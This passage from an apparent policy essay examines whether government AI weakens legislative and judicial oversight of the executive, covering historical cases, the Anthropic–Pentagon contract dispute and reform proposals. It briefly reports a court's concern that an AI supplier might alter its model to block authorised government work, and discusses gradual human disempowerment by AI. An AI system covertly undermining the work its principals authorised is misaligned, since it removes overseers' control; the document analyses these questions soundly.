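Britain also has nuclear missiles, and its prime minister can order their use. Yet in August 2013 the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against military action in Syria, and the government dropped the plan even though no statute required the Commons' approval. A later government bombed Syria in 2018 without a prior vote. Still, the 2013 vote shows that a legislature can keep its influence over ordinary wars in a country with nuclear weapons.

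The American case supports premise 4 better than premise 5. In 1973 Congress overrode President Nixon's veto to pass the War Powers Resolution, which set a 60-day limit on unauthorised fighting and let Congress order troops home without the president's signature. Ten years later the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated case that Congress can't bind the executive through resolutions that bypass the president. When Congress passed measures in 2019 and 2020 to limit military action in Yemen and against Iran, President Trump vetoed both, and Congress failed to override either veto. Since 2016 members have proposed requiring a declaration of war before any first use of nuclear weapons, but none of these proposals has succeeded, and after eighty years this check has still not recovered.

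### Expensive armies and early modern assemblies

Medieval rulers in much of Europe needed an assembly of nobles, clergy and towns to approve new taxes. From about 1500, gunpowder, stronger fortresses and larger armies made war far more expensive. Brian Downing's *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992) argues that rulers who had to extract the money and men for long wars from their own territory, as in France and Brandenburg-Prussia, built armies and tax administrations strong enough to override their assemblies. Assemblies did better in countries that could avoid this pressure. The sea protected England, the Dutch could pay from trade and credit, and Sweden made the lands it occupied pay for much of its fighting.

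In 1653 the assembly of Brandenburg granted its ruler, Frederick William, 530,000 thalers over six years for soldiers. In return he confirmed the nobles' powers over their peasants. The full assembly never met again. After war began in 1655, he used his troops to collect taxes the assembly hadn't approved. Frederick William also ruled the Duchy of Prussia, where his soldiers arrested a leading opponent, Hieronymus Roth, in 1662. Roth died in prison 16 years later.

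This story shows all three degrees of intention. Nobody improved cannon to weaken assemblies. A prince who disliked the expense couldn't stop the arms race alone, because his neighbours would have kept arming. Frederick William then turned the army against the people who had paid for it, and the nobles had little reason to resist, since the bargain protected what they cared about most.

Britain after 1689 is the hardest case for a simple version of the theory. It fought a series of expensive wars and, as John Brewer showed in *The Sinews of Power* (1989), taxed its people heavily to pay for them. Yet Parliament met every year and became stronger, because lenders trusted debts that it guaranteed. Downing can attribute this to Britain's wealth, navy and allies. Thomas Ertman, in *Birth of the Leviathan* (1997), puts more weight on how assemblies were organised before the pressure began. He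 thinks those based on counties and towns could resist rulers better than those with a separate chamber for each social rank.

Military technology made war more expensive for everyone, but its effect on assemblies depended on whether rulers still needed their consent to fund wars. AI's effect on legislatures probably also depends on whether agencies still need their consent. A legislature can still control an agency that has to ask it for money, data and legal authority every year, however good the agency's software is.

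### Party loyalty

Checks can also fail for reasons unrelated to technology. In a 2006 article, "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that Madison failed to foresee political parties. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* explains their view that members of Congress who share the president's party have little reason to restrain him to protect Congress as an institution. One party has controlled both elected branches more often than not since 1832.

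Levinson and Pildes don't expect the courts to compensate, because judges usually accept what a president does if Congress has authorised it or kept silent. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court held that Congress's broad authorisation of force in September 2001 was enough to justify military detentions. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* argues that the famous confrontations between Congress and presidents would not have happened if one party had controlled both. According to Election Law Blog, the constitutional scholar Stephen Gardbaum extends the idea to other forms of government and to the voting systems that shape their parties.

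Party labels don't explain everything, though. The law professor Cass Sunstein called the article important but thought its thesis overstated in places. He pointed to a Republican committee chairman who had tried, without much success, to protect Congress's power under a Republican president. Elinson argues that disagreement within parties also matters, citing the impeachments of Presidents Clinton and Trump and attempts to reform immigration, healthcare and social security. In the Syria vote in London, for example, the governing coalition had a majority but lost because 39 of its own members voted against it.

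Levinson and Pildes's work on party loyalty offers a simpler explanation than AI for much of what happened after the strike on the school in Minab. The committee chairman who wasn't looking for detail about AI targeting belonged to the president's party. But party loyalty mostly affects whether legislators want to investigate, not whether they can understand what they find. An opposition that wins control of a committee still needs people who can examine the software.

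### Powers that Congress gave away

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) is a much clearer case of deliberate change. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair business practices, and the same law let presidents dismiss its five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The Court upheld that protection in 1935, and Congress set up dozens of other agencies in a similar way. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court ruled six to three in June 2026 that he had the power to do so.

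Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to voters. Justice Gorsuch agreed but worried about the consequences. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and decide disputes as well as enforce the law, quite possibly because it expected them to be independent. Gorsuch wrote that the agencies can still judge disputes in-house, but now under White House control. He also noted that a president could combine powers over broadcasting, trade and finance against one disfavoured business. Coordinating so many agencies takes a lot of staff work, which AI could make cheaper.

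Gorsuch describes a "ratchet effect" that bears on premise 4. Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it can veto the bill that would take it back. Congress then needs two thirds of each house to override the veto, so a president with the support of 34 of the 100 senators can keep the power. The same obstacle would make it hard for Congress to take back powers it gave an agency because the agency's AI worked well.

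Congress did not intend this result when it created the agencies, but the president and the Court acted deliberately. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling would transform the agencies in ways their creators had tried to avoid. Roberts would answer that it restored the balance the Constitution requires. On either view, a great deal of legal power moved to the presidency without any help from AI. But the shift had limits. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that in a related case, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the US central bank, keep her job for now.

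### Democratic decline before and after AI

Data from many countries also point to older causes of democratic decline. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. It uses an index from 0 to 1 that combines fair elections with civil liberties and limits on the executive. Weighted by population, the world average peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by about 30 per cent, so the decline started well before governments could use language models. Media censorship is the most common method of weakening democracy, used in 32 of the 44 countries, followed by repression of civil society, used in 30.

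The US score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. Agencies adopt software too slowly to explain a fall within one year. A new president whose party controlled Congress is a far better explanation.

Nord and colleagues also report that American elections remained stable, but this partly reflects how the index works. Experts score many features of elections only in election years, so the 2025 scores for these features are based on the 2024 vote, according to V-Dem, the institute behind the index.

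The index would probably miss a gradual effect of AI anyway. It relies on experts' judgments, and an expert on American politics can hardly overlook a president who dismisses regulators but is unlikely to notice if judges have less time for each warrant. The data are strong evidence that AI did not cause the present decline, but weak evidence about whether AI is adding to it.

### Telling AI's effect from the others

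The American midterms have set up a partial test of whether AI itself makes oversight harder. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, while the president and the AI systems the executive uses will stay the same. If committees soon get the documents and explanations they lacked before, party loyalty was probably the main obstacle. If they issue subpoenas, receive what they asked for and still can't work out how an agency reached its decisions, the technology matters too. A refusal to comply would be weak evidence about AI, since presidents refused Congress documents long before they had it.

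Researchers could also compare agencies that adopt AI at different times. Suppose two groups of agencies each answer 80 per cent of auditors' questions on time. Three years after the first group adopts AI, it answers 60 per cent on time, while the second group, still without AI, answers 70 per cent. A change of president or party control that affects both groups equally would explain the 10 points that both lost. AI could explain the additional 10 points that only the first group lost.

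This comparison fails if agency heads who dislike auditors also tend to buy AI early. Governments could avoid the problem by randomly choosing which agencies use AI first. If British ministers picked the forces for their police AI trials at random, researchers could check whether courts excluded evidence less often in those forces' cases, and whether defence lawyers had more trouble getting documents. Most trials of police technology measure only crime or time saved, so researchers would also need to collect data from courts and defence lawyers.

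Investigators need emails, drafts and legal advice to establish whether anyone intended the result, as they did with Robodebt, because numbers don't measure intent. Premise 5 would be supported if these records showed that officials wanted an efficient agency, and weakened if they showed that officials chose a system because auditors couldn't follow it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* takes unintended shifts much further than the five premises do. It argues that states serve their citizens both because citizens can vote governments out and because states need them to pay taxes, run offices and fight. The second reason is easy to overlook because states have always needed their citizens. If AI did most of this work, governments could keep holding elections but would have much less reason to serve their citizens.

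Taxes are one example. Labour has received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, but if AI systems did the work, a government might get most of its money from the profits they generated. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this with states that can neglect their taxpayers because they fund themselves from oil. Automating police forces and armies would leave fewer people in them who might refuse an order. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, they could become so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them.

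The balance can shift without anyone planning it. A government may automate because rival states are doing so, because software costs less than officials, or because software doesn't take bribes or build a following of its own. For a while the results might look excellent, with less crime and better public services. Efforts to fix one problem may also worsen another. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on the state just as it stops needing them.

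This danger is different from an imbalance between institutions. Courts, parliament and ministers could keep restraining one another while all of them stopped responding to the public. The executive could also become too powerful for the courts to restrain in a country that still depended on its workers and soldiers.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* when the paper appeared. He argued that if developers could cheaply make AI systems do what their users want, people could rely on AI to advise them and look after their interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* maintains that aligning individual systems isn't enough. A ministry's model would serve the ministry, and a citizen whose own model serves her faithfully may learn exactly what is happening but be unable to stop it. Greenblatt's objection is stronger while citizens still have votes and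 property, because good advice would help them act together early.

The comparison with oil states is also disputed. In a 2011 study of records going back to 1800, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic over time. Michael Ross replied that the harm appears from the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may therefore do more to keep existing autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies.

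Pensioners are another reason for doubt. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet parties in rich democracies compete hard for their votes. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and nobody has seen how a government would behave if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position.

### When the state is too weak

AI could also leave the executive too weak to do its job. Bullock and colleagues use an idea from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only while state and society are both strong and neither dominates. The corridor runs between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that society can't control, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that can't enforce the law or protect anyone. Acemoglu and Robinson think state and society must both keep growing stronger to stay in the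 corridor, so a legislature could fall behind even if its own power stays the same.

Bullock and colleagues warn that AI as capable as skilled professionals could push societies out of the corridor in either direction, though they also propose ways to stay inside it. Surveillance and automated administration could make the state too strong. But if private groups gained powerful AI faster than the government, people might see the state as less useful and legitimate. For instance, a company could understand a market far better than its regulator, or give people quicker and more trusted rulings on their disputes than the courts.

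Cheap AI could also reverse the earlier example of the swamped tribunal, in which an appeal against a notice for 400 cost 300. If AI cut the cost to 10, anyone with more than a 2.5 per cent chance of success would gain on average by appealing. That would help thousands of people with wrong notices who now give up, but nearly everyone with a correct notice would appeal too. An agency that had to wait for a ruling before collecting would soon collect very little.

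Governments can still resist by licensing companies, taxing them and buying the same models. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon retaliated against it. Small or poor states have much less leverage over a foreign AI company, so they probably face a greater danger of a weak state than the United States or China does.

The two dangers make it harder to correct the balance. A legislature that fears a powerful tax office could deny it AI, but the tax office might then be the only one without AI. Poland had this problem in Downing's period. Its nobles kept the assembly strong and the king weak, and from 1652 a single member's veto could end a session and cancel what it had passed. The country never built an army to match its neighbours'. Poland abolished the veto in May 1791, but by the end of 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up all of its territory.

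## Proposals for keeping courts and legislatures in step

Several proposals for controlling government AI would slow the executive down, which carries a milder form of the risk that Poland ran with its veto. Others try to speed up the bodies that check the executive. The proposals address different parts of the problem, so a country could adopt one and still have most of the problem.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

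The most detailed American proposal followed a contract dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, whose AI model, Claude, US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told the company in autumn 2025 to drop its limits on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance. Both limits were only contract terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

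Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over the military. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

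Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that it had to sue in two courts because the department had designated the company under two laws. The California court temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. It also said that the department was free to choose another supplier.

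On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other designation. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

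As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic, a rich company, got its first ruling within four weeks, while people with Robodebt debts waited years. But both courts in Anthropic's dispute were judging how the government had treated a supplier, and neither decided whether the military may use AI to watch Americans. If Anthropic had accepted the clause, there would have been no case.

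### O'Keefe's approval plan

Cullen O'Keefe, one of the lawyers who suspect that AI will strengthen the executive, wants Congress to settle questions about an AI system's design before agencies start using it. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) argues that Congress can't write rules in advance for every design choice, but can judge a particular system, much as the Senate judges a nominee for high office. If one system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as who ran the department.

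Congress would first list "protected use cases", the functions most open to abuse. O'Keefe's candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Many agencies would have no protected use cases. Approval might be needed, for example, for a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Such a system could find thousands of previously unknown crimes, and a malicious government could use it only against its opponents.

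Congress would then ban AI in the protected uses by default. Officials who knowingly broke the ban, and suppliers who knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe suggests permanent exemptions for development and testing, and for narrow AI systems, which seem unlikely to replace civil servants on a destabilising scale. Congress would pay generously for the testing, since suppliers might otherwise avoid work that Congress could later reject.

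Once a system was ready, the president would send Congress a detailed submission describing the model, its safeguards and its test results, and setting out who could use it, for what purposes, and which later changes the agency could make. Committees could negotiate for further terms, such as an expiry date, automatic reports, or a clause cancelling the approval if the agency broke a condition. Congress would then vote on an ordinary bill that approved this system and left the ban in place for all others.

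Congress would set up its own office of AI experts to judge the submissions. Some staff would work for the majority party, some for the minority party, and some for both. They would run tests, look for weaknesses in other people's tests, and let members try prototypes in secure rooms.

The plan would mainly make premise 2 false, because an agency would no longer gain new tasks automatically as its software improved. It would also reverse the ratchet that Justice Gorsuch described. Under a default ban, a president who wanted to use AI in a protected function would need a majority in both houses, and the ban would stand if Congress did nothing. But Congress would first have to pass the ban, and the president could veto it. The ban may have the best chance of becoming law as part of a budget that the president badly needs.

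### Gridlock and delay

O'Keefe calls it reasonable to worry about giving complex technical decisions to a deadlocked Congress, but thinks that automating the executive without more oversight would be disastrous. O'Keefe adds that the early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of soldiers and their daily rations. They supervised a tiny government, though. Under the Senate's current rules, most bills also need 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators could block every system, including those most voters wanted.

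Congress could guarantee a simple-majority vote by a deadline, as it began doing for trade agreements in 1974. But those rules barred amendments, and the approval plan relies on members demanding changes.

Delay would be hardest to manage when models improve quickly. Suppose approval takes nine months and the supplier releases a better model every six. The agency will always be using an old model unless the law lets it switch, but if it switches, the test results Congress saw will describe a system the agency no longer uses. O'Keefe would allow security fixes and forbid riskier uses, but a new model for the same use falls between the two. Congress could let its experts approve a replacement that passed the original tests, which would be quick but would move the real decision from elected members to their staff.

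The plan would also miss much of what police already do with AI, because it would not cover narrow AI, such as burglary forecasting, or state and local forces, which do most American policing. In a parliamentary system, the government's majority would usually approve its submissions, so the main benefit would be that the opposition and the press could read them.

If Congress counted penalty notices as a protected use, it could refuse to approve the software in the backlog example until someone funded 17,500 more hearings a year. The ban would not have covered Robodebt, because that scheme used arithmetic to collect welfare debts. Parliament might still have seen the 2014 legal advice if officials had been required to submit Robodebt for approval and had been honest about the advice.

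### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to have experts of this kind. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The office wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from nuclear war to medical tests. In 1984 it published a paper concluding that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to be a basis for policy, which annoyed the Reagan administration. The office's supporters said its review of a plan to replace the Social Security Administration's computers saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

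Some members complained that the reports took too long, often more than a year, and some Republicans thought the office favoured Democrats. After Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own costs, Congress ended the office's funding of about 22 million dollars a year, and the office closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The House tried to do so in 2019, but the final budget left out the money. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, set up its own science and technology team.

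Congress gave up this expertise itself, rather than losing it to a president. Premise 4 can therefore come true because a legislature weakens itself, and a new office would face the same danger. O'Keefe's separate party staffs might help, since each party would have experts it trusted and a reason to defend their budget, but they might also produce two rival accounts of every test.

Other parliaments have kept their technology assessment offices, Britain's since 1989 and Germany's since 1990. The British office mostly writes briefings of a few pages, which avoids the complaint about slow reports. Such an office could have warned the legislators in the backlog example that a falling success rate on appeal did not mean fewer wrong notices. An analyst in Canberra could have shown in an afternoon how averaging distorted a student's income. But the Australian parliament already had a committee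 that criticised Robodebt, and ministers responded by citing the ombudsman's report.

### AI for judges

A country could give courts and legislatures better tools instead of slowing the executive. This would make premise 1 false if courts and legislatures gained as much as the police, and premise 4 false if they caught up soon enough. Many judges have started to use AI, though not often. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60 per cent had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research.

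Judges with an interest in AI may have been more likely to answer. If none of the 390 judges who did not answer used it, the true share would be about 14 per cent. The survey did not measure whether AI helped judges decide more cases or decide them better. Of the judges who answered, 45.5 per cent said the court administration had offered them no AI training, and about a quarter had no official policy on AI for their staff.

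Two federal judges admitted in 2025 that their staff had used generative AI to draft orders containing serious mistakes. The orders misquoted state law, named people who had nothing to do with the case and included made-up quotations from defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. One judge now requires a second independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all the cases it cites. The other banned his clerks and interns from drafting with AI. Lawyers in the two cases noticed the mistakes, but a person without a lawyer might not have, so there are probably other errors that no one has found.

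Brazil has gone much further, with 140 AI systems at different stages of use in 62 courts and judicial councils, according to Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025). Courts developed many of these systems without coordinating, which the institute says makes it harder for outsiders to supervise the tools. The national council that oversees the courts issued new rules in 2025, and training is now mandatory, according to Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government.

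The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, Germany, has tried AI on a backlog much like the invented one. After car makers were caught cheating on emissions tests, the court had more than 13,000 diesel appeals pending in 2023, with hundreds more arriving. From 2022 it worked with IBM on an assistant that picks out facts such as the type of engine and groups similar appeals, which judges then decide. Grouping would help the tribunal in the backlog example most if its 20,000 appeals raised only a few dozen different questions, but would help little if every notice were wrong for its own reason.

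Grouping would have helped less with Robodebt, because tribunal members had already found the flaw and the department avoided a public ruling on it. Another German reform suits that problem better. Since October 2024, Germany's highest civil court has been able to choose one appeal from a mass dispute as a lead case and publish its answer even if the parties settle. Under a similar rule in Australia, the department could not have avoided a ruling by dropping Masterton's debt. However, the German reform covers civil claims, not welfare disputes.

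### AI for legislators and auditors

Legislators have mostly used AI for drafting and summaries. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) reports that about 20 per cent of staff in US state legislatures were using it by the end of 2024, and another 40 per cent were considering it. In September 2025 the US House of Representatives announced it would offer Microsoft Copilot to up to 6,000 staff.

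These tools don't always strengthen the legislature, and could make it a weaker check even if they make it faster. France's tax administration developed a model that civil servants use to sort and summarise amendments so that ministers can respond to them. Schneier and Sanders describe it as help for parliament in considering amendments. It may improve the debate, but it mostly saves time for the executive. Schneier and Sanders also warn that members who use AI to write down what their party leaders want will give those leaders more power.

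The evidence is better for auditors. Since 2017 Brazil's federal audit court has used a program called Alice to read new government tenders every day and alert auditors to possible irregularities. It can do so because the law requires agencies to publish their tenders. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. One of the other six was a crime-forecasting system that the police had not checked for bias. The Dutch auditors relied more on their legal right to see the systems than on clever software.

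O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could build such access into the executive's own AI, so that it sent live reports to congressional committees or complied automatically with their subpoenas. They also suggest an AI auditor that could inspect a secret system without revealing its secrets. This might open both of Deeks's black boxes a little, provided that Congress controlled the auditor. If the agency maintained it, Congress would have to trust the agency's own software to report on its AI.

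Courts and legislatures can depend on the executive even for their own AI tools. Anthropic's 2025 agreement to supply Claude to all three branches was with the General Services Administration, an executive agency that buys for the government. A legislature that wants independent tools therefore needs its own contracts, and probably more than one supplier. That costs more, though much less than hiring as many people as the ministries have.

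### The EU ban on some crime prediction

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use, including by police, of AI that relies solely on profiling a person, or on their personality traits and characteristics, to assess or predict their risk of committing a crime. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car among these characteristics.

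The word "solely" leaves many uses outside the ban. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Software that predicts reoffending by combining a profile with other evidence can be legal as a "high-risk" system, and will have to meet standards for data, records and human oversight once those duties apply. The preamble also leaves out tools that use suspicious transactions to detect financial fraud by companies, or known trafficking routes to help customs officers find drugs. None of the Act applies to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

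The ban also generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, so a police force in Paris could use the kind of burglary map tested in Los Angeles. Read literally, the ban might not even cover Chicago's list, because the model behind it estimated people's risk of being killed rather than their risk of killing someone.

The ban could make premise 1 false for one small group of tools. It probably does little harm, because predictions based only on a person's traits have no strong record of preventing crime. It could fail if police add a token fact or a hurried human review to a score that still decides the outcome. A court would need records showing how much weight officers gave the score, and the police would hold them.

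Rules for high-risk AI also cover tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law. The safeguards are sensible, but a court with one technician may take longer to comply than a national police force, which would widen the gap between them.

The ban wouldn't affect the penalty notices in the backlog example, which concern violations that have already happened. It also wouldn't have applied to Robodebt, which didn't predict crimes.

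### Tying enforcement to review capacity

Under another proposal, an agency could issue more notices only if the tribunal could review them. If the tribunal can hear C appeals a year and people contest a share a of notices, the largest number of notices N without a growing backlog is

N = C / a

The tribunal in the backlog example can hear 2,500 appeals a year, and people contest 20 per cent of notices, so under such a rule the agency could send 12,500 notices a year. It would have to pay for more hearings before sending 100,000. If a hearing cost 300, each extra notice would add an average of 60 to the tribunal's costs, which a notice for 400 could easily cover. The rule would counter premise 3, because the agency could no longer generate more appeals than the tribunal can hear.

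No existing law seems to limit an agency's decisions in this way, but several rules come close. British ministries must estimate how a new policy will affect courts and prisons, and are normally expected to cover the extra cost. When Minnesota wrote sentencing guidelines in the late 1970s, its legislature told the drafters to consider how many prisoners the state could hold, and they treated that number as an almost fixed limit.

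Canada limits delay instead of volume. In *R v Jordan* (2016), its Supreme Court held that a criminal case should normally finish trial within 18 months in a provincial court or 30 months in a superior court. If it takes longer without a good reason, the judge must stop the case. An earlier ruling on delay led Ontario to drop more than 47,000 charges in under a year, many of them presumably against guilty people.

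A Canadian rule, applied to the backlog example, would cancel any notice whose appeal the tribunal had not heard within a year. The tribunal would hear 2,500 of the 20,000 appeals, and the other 17,500 notices would lapse. Every wrong notice would either be overturned or lapse, but 15,750 correct ones would lapse too. The agency would lose so much money that it would probably ask the legislature for more tribunal members.

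Both versions have a serious flaw. Because they count appeals, an agency could meet either one by making it harder to appeal. If confusing letters cut the share of people who appeal from 20 to 2.5 per cent, the formula would allow 100,000 notices a year. Robodebt would have passed easily because it drew few appeals.

The tribunal, or an auditor, could avoid this by examining a random sample of 1,000 notices a year, whether or not anyone has complained. If 2 per cent of all notices are wrong, the sample will contain about 20 wrong ones, which would show that the true rate is probably between 1 and 3 per cent. A sample of this size is almost as accurate for a million notices as for 10,000, so review would not have to grow with enforcement. The legislature could then forbid the agency to expand while its error rate was above a set limit.

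American states already have to check a random sample of food-benefit cases every month. Federal staff recheck some of them, and states with persistently high error rates can owe the federal government money. If someone outside the Australian department had recalculated a few hundred Robodebt debts from payslips in 2016, the problem would have been obvious before the government had collected most of the money. Sampling can show that a system makes errors, but it doesn't help a person whose wrong notice isn't in the sample, so people would still need a right of appeal.

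### Expiry dates for new powers

When a law granting power to the executive has an expiry date, the executive must ask the legislature to renew it. From 1689, for example, the English parliament authorised military discipline for only short periods, usually a year, so a king who wanted a lawful standing army had to keep calling parliament. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Legislatures nearly always renew these powers, but they can set conditions each time.

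An expiry date works against premise 4 because the legislature doesn't need a majority to take the power back. But this depends heavily on information about how the power is used. The American phone-records programme relied on a section of the Patriot Act that Congress repeatedly extended while the programme was secret. After Snowden's leak, Congress had to decide what to do at the next expiry date, and it cut the programme back in June 2015, one day after the section lapsed. Congress let the power lapse again in March 2020 and did not renew it.

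Congress can also expand a power when it renews it. In 2008 it allowed the government to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and it renewed this power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant before officials searched the data for information about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The law that passed required more kinds of companies to help.

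The main drawback of expiry dates is the time they would take from legislators. If each of the 445 high-impact uses of AI in US agencies needed a new law every five years, Congress would have to pass 89 a year. In 2023 and 2024 together it passed fewer than 300 laws of any kind. Congress could limit expiry dates to the few systems that affect liberty most, or group many systems in one bill, but members would have less time to consider each system in a grouped bill.

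In the backlog example, if the agency's new power expired after three years, the legislature would have to decide whether to renew it. Seeing that only 10 per cent of appeals succeeded, the legislature would probably renew the power unless somebody had also checked a random sample. Robodebt relied on no new power that could have expired, so an expiry date would have had to apply to the system itself. A two-year limit would have ended the scheme in 2017, shortly after Carney's ruling and the ombudsman's report, unless parliament voted to keep it.
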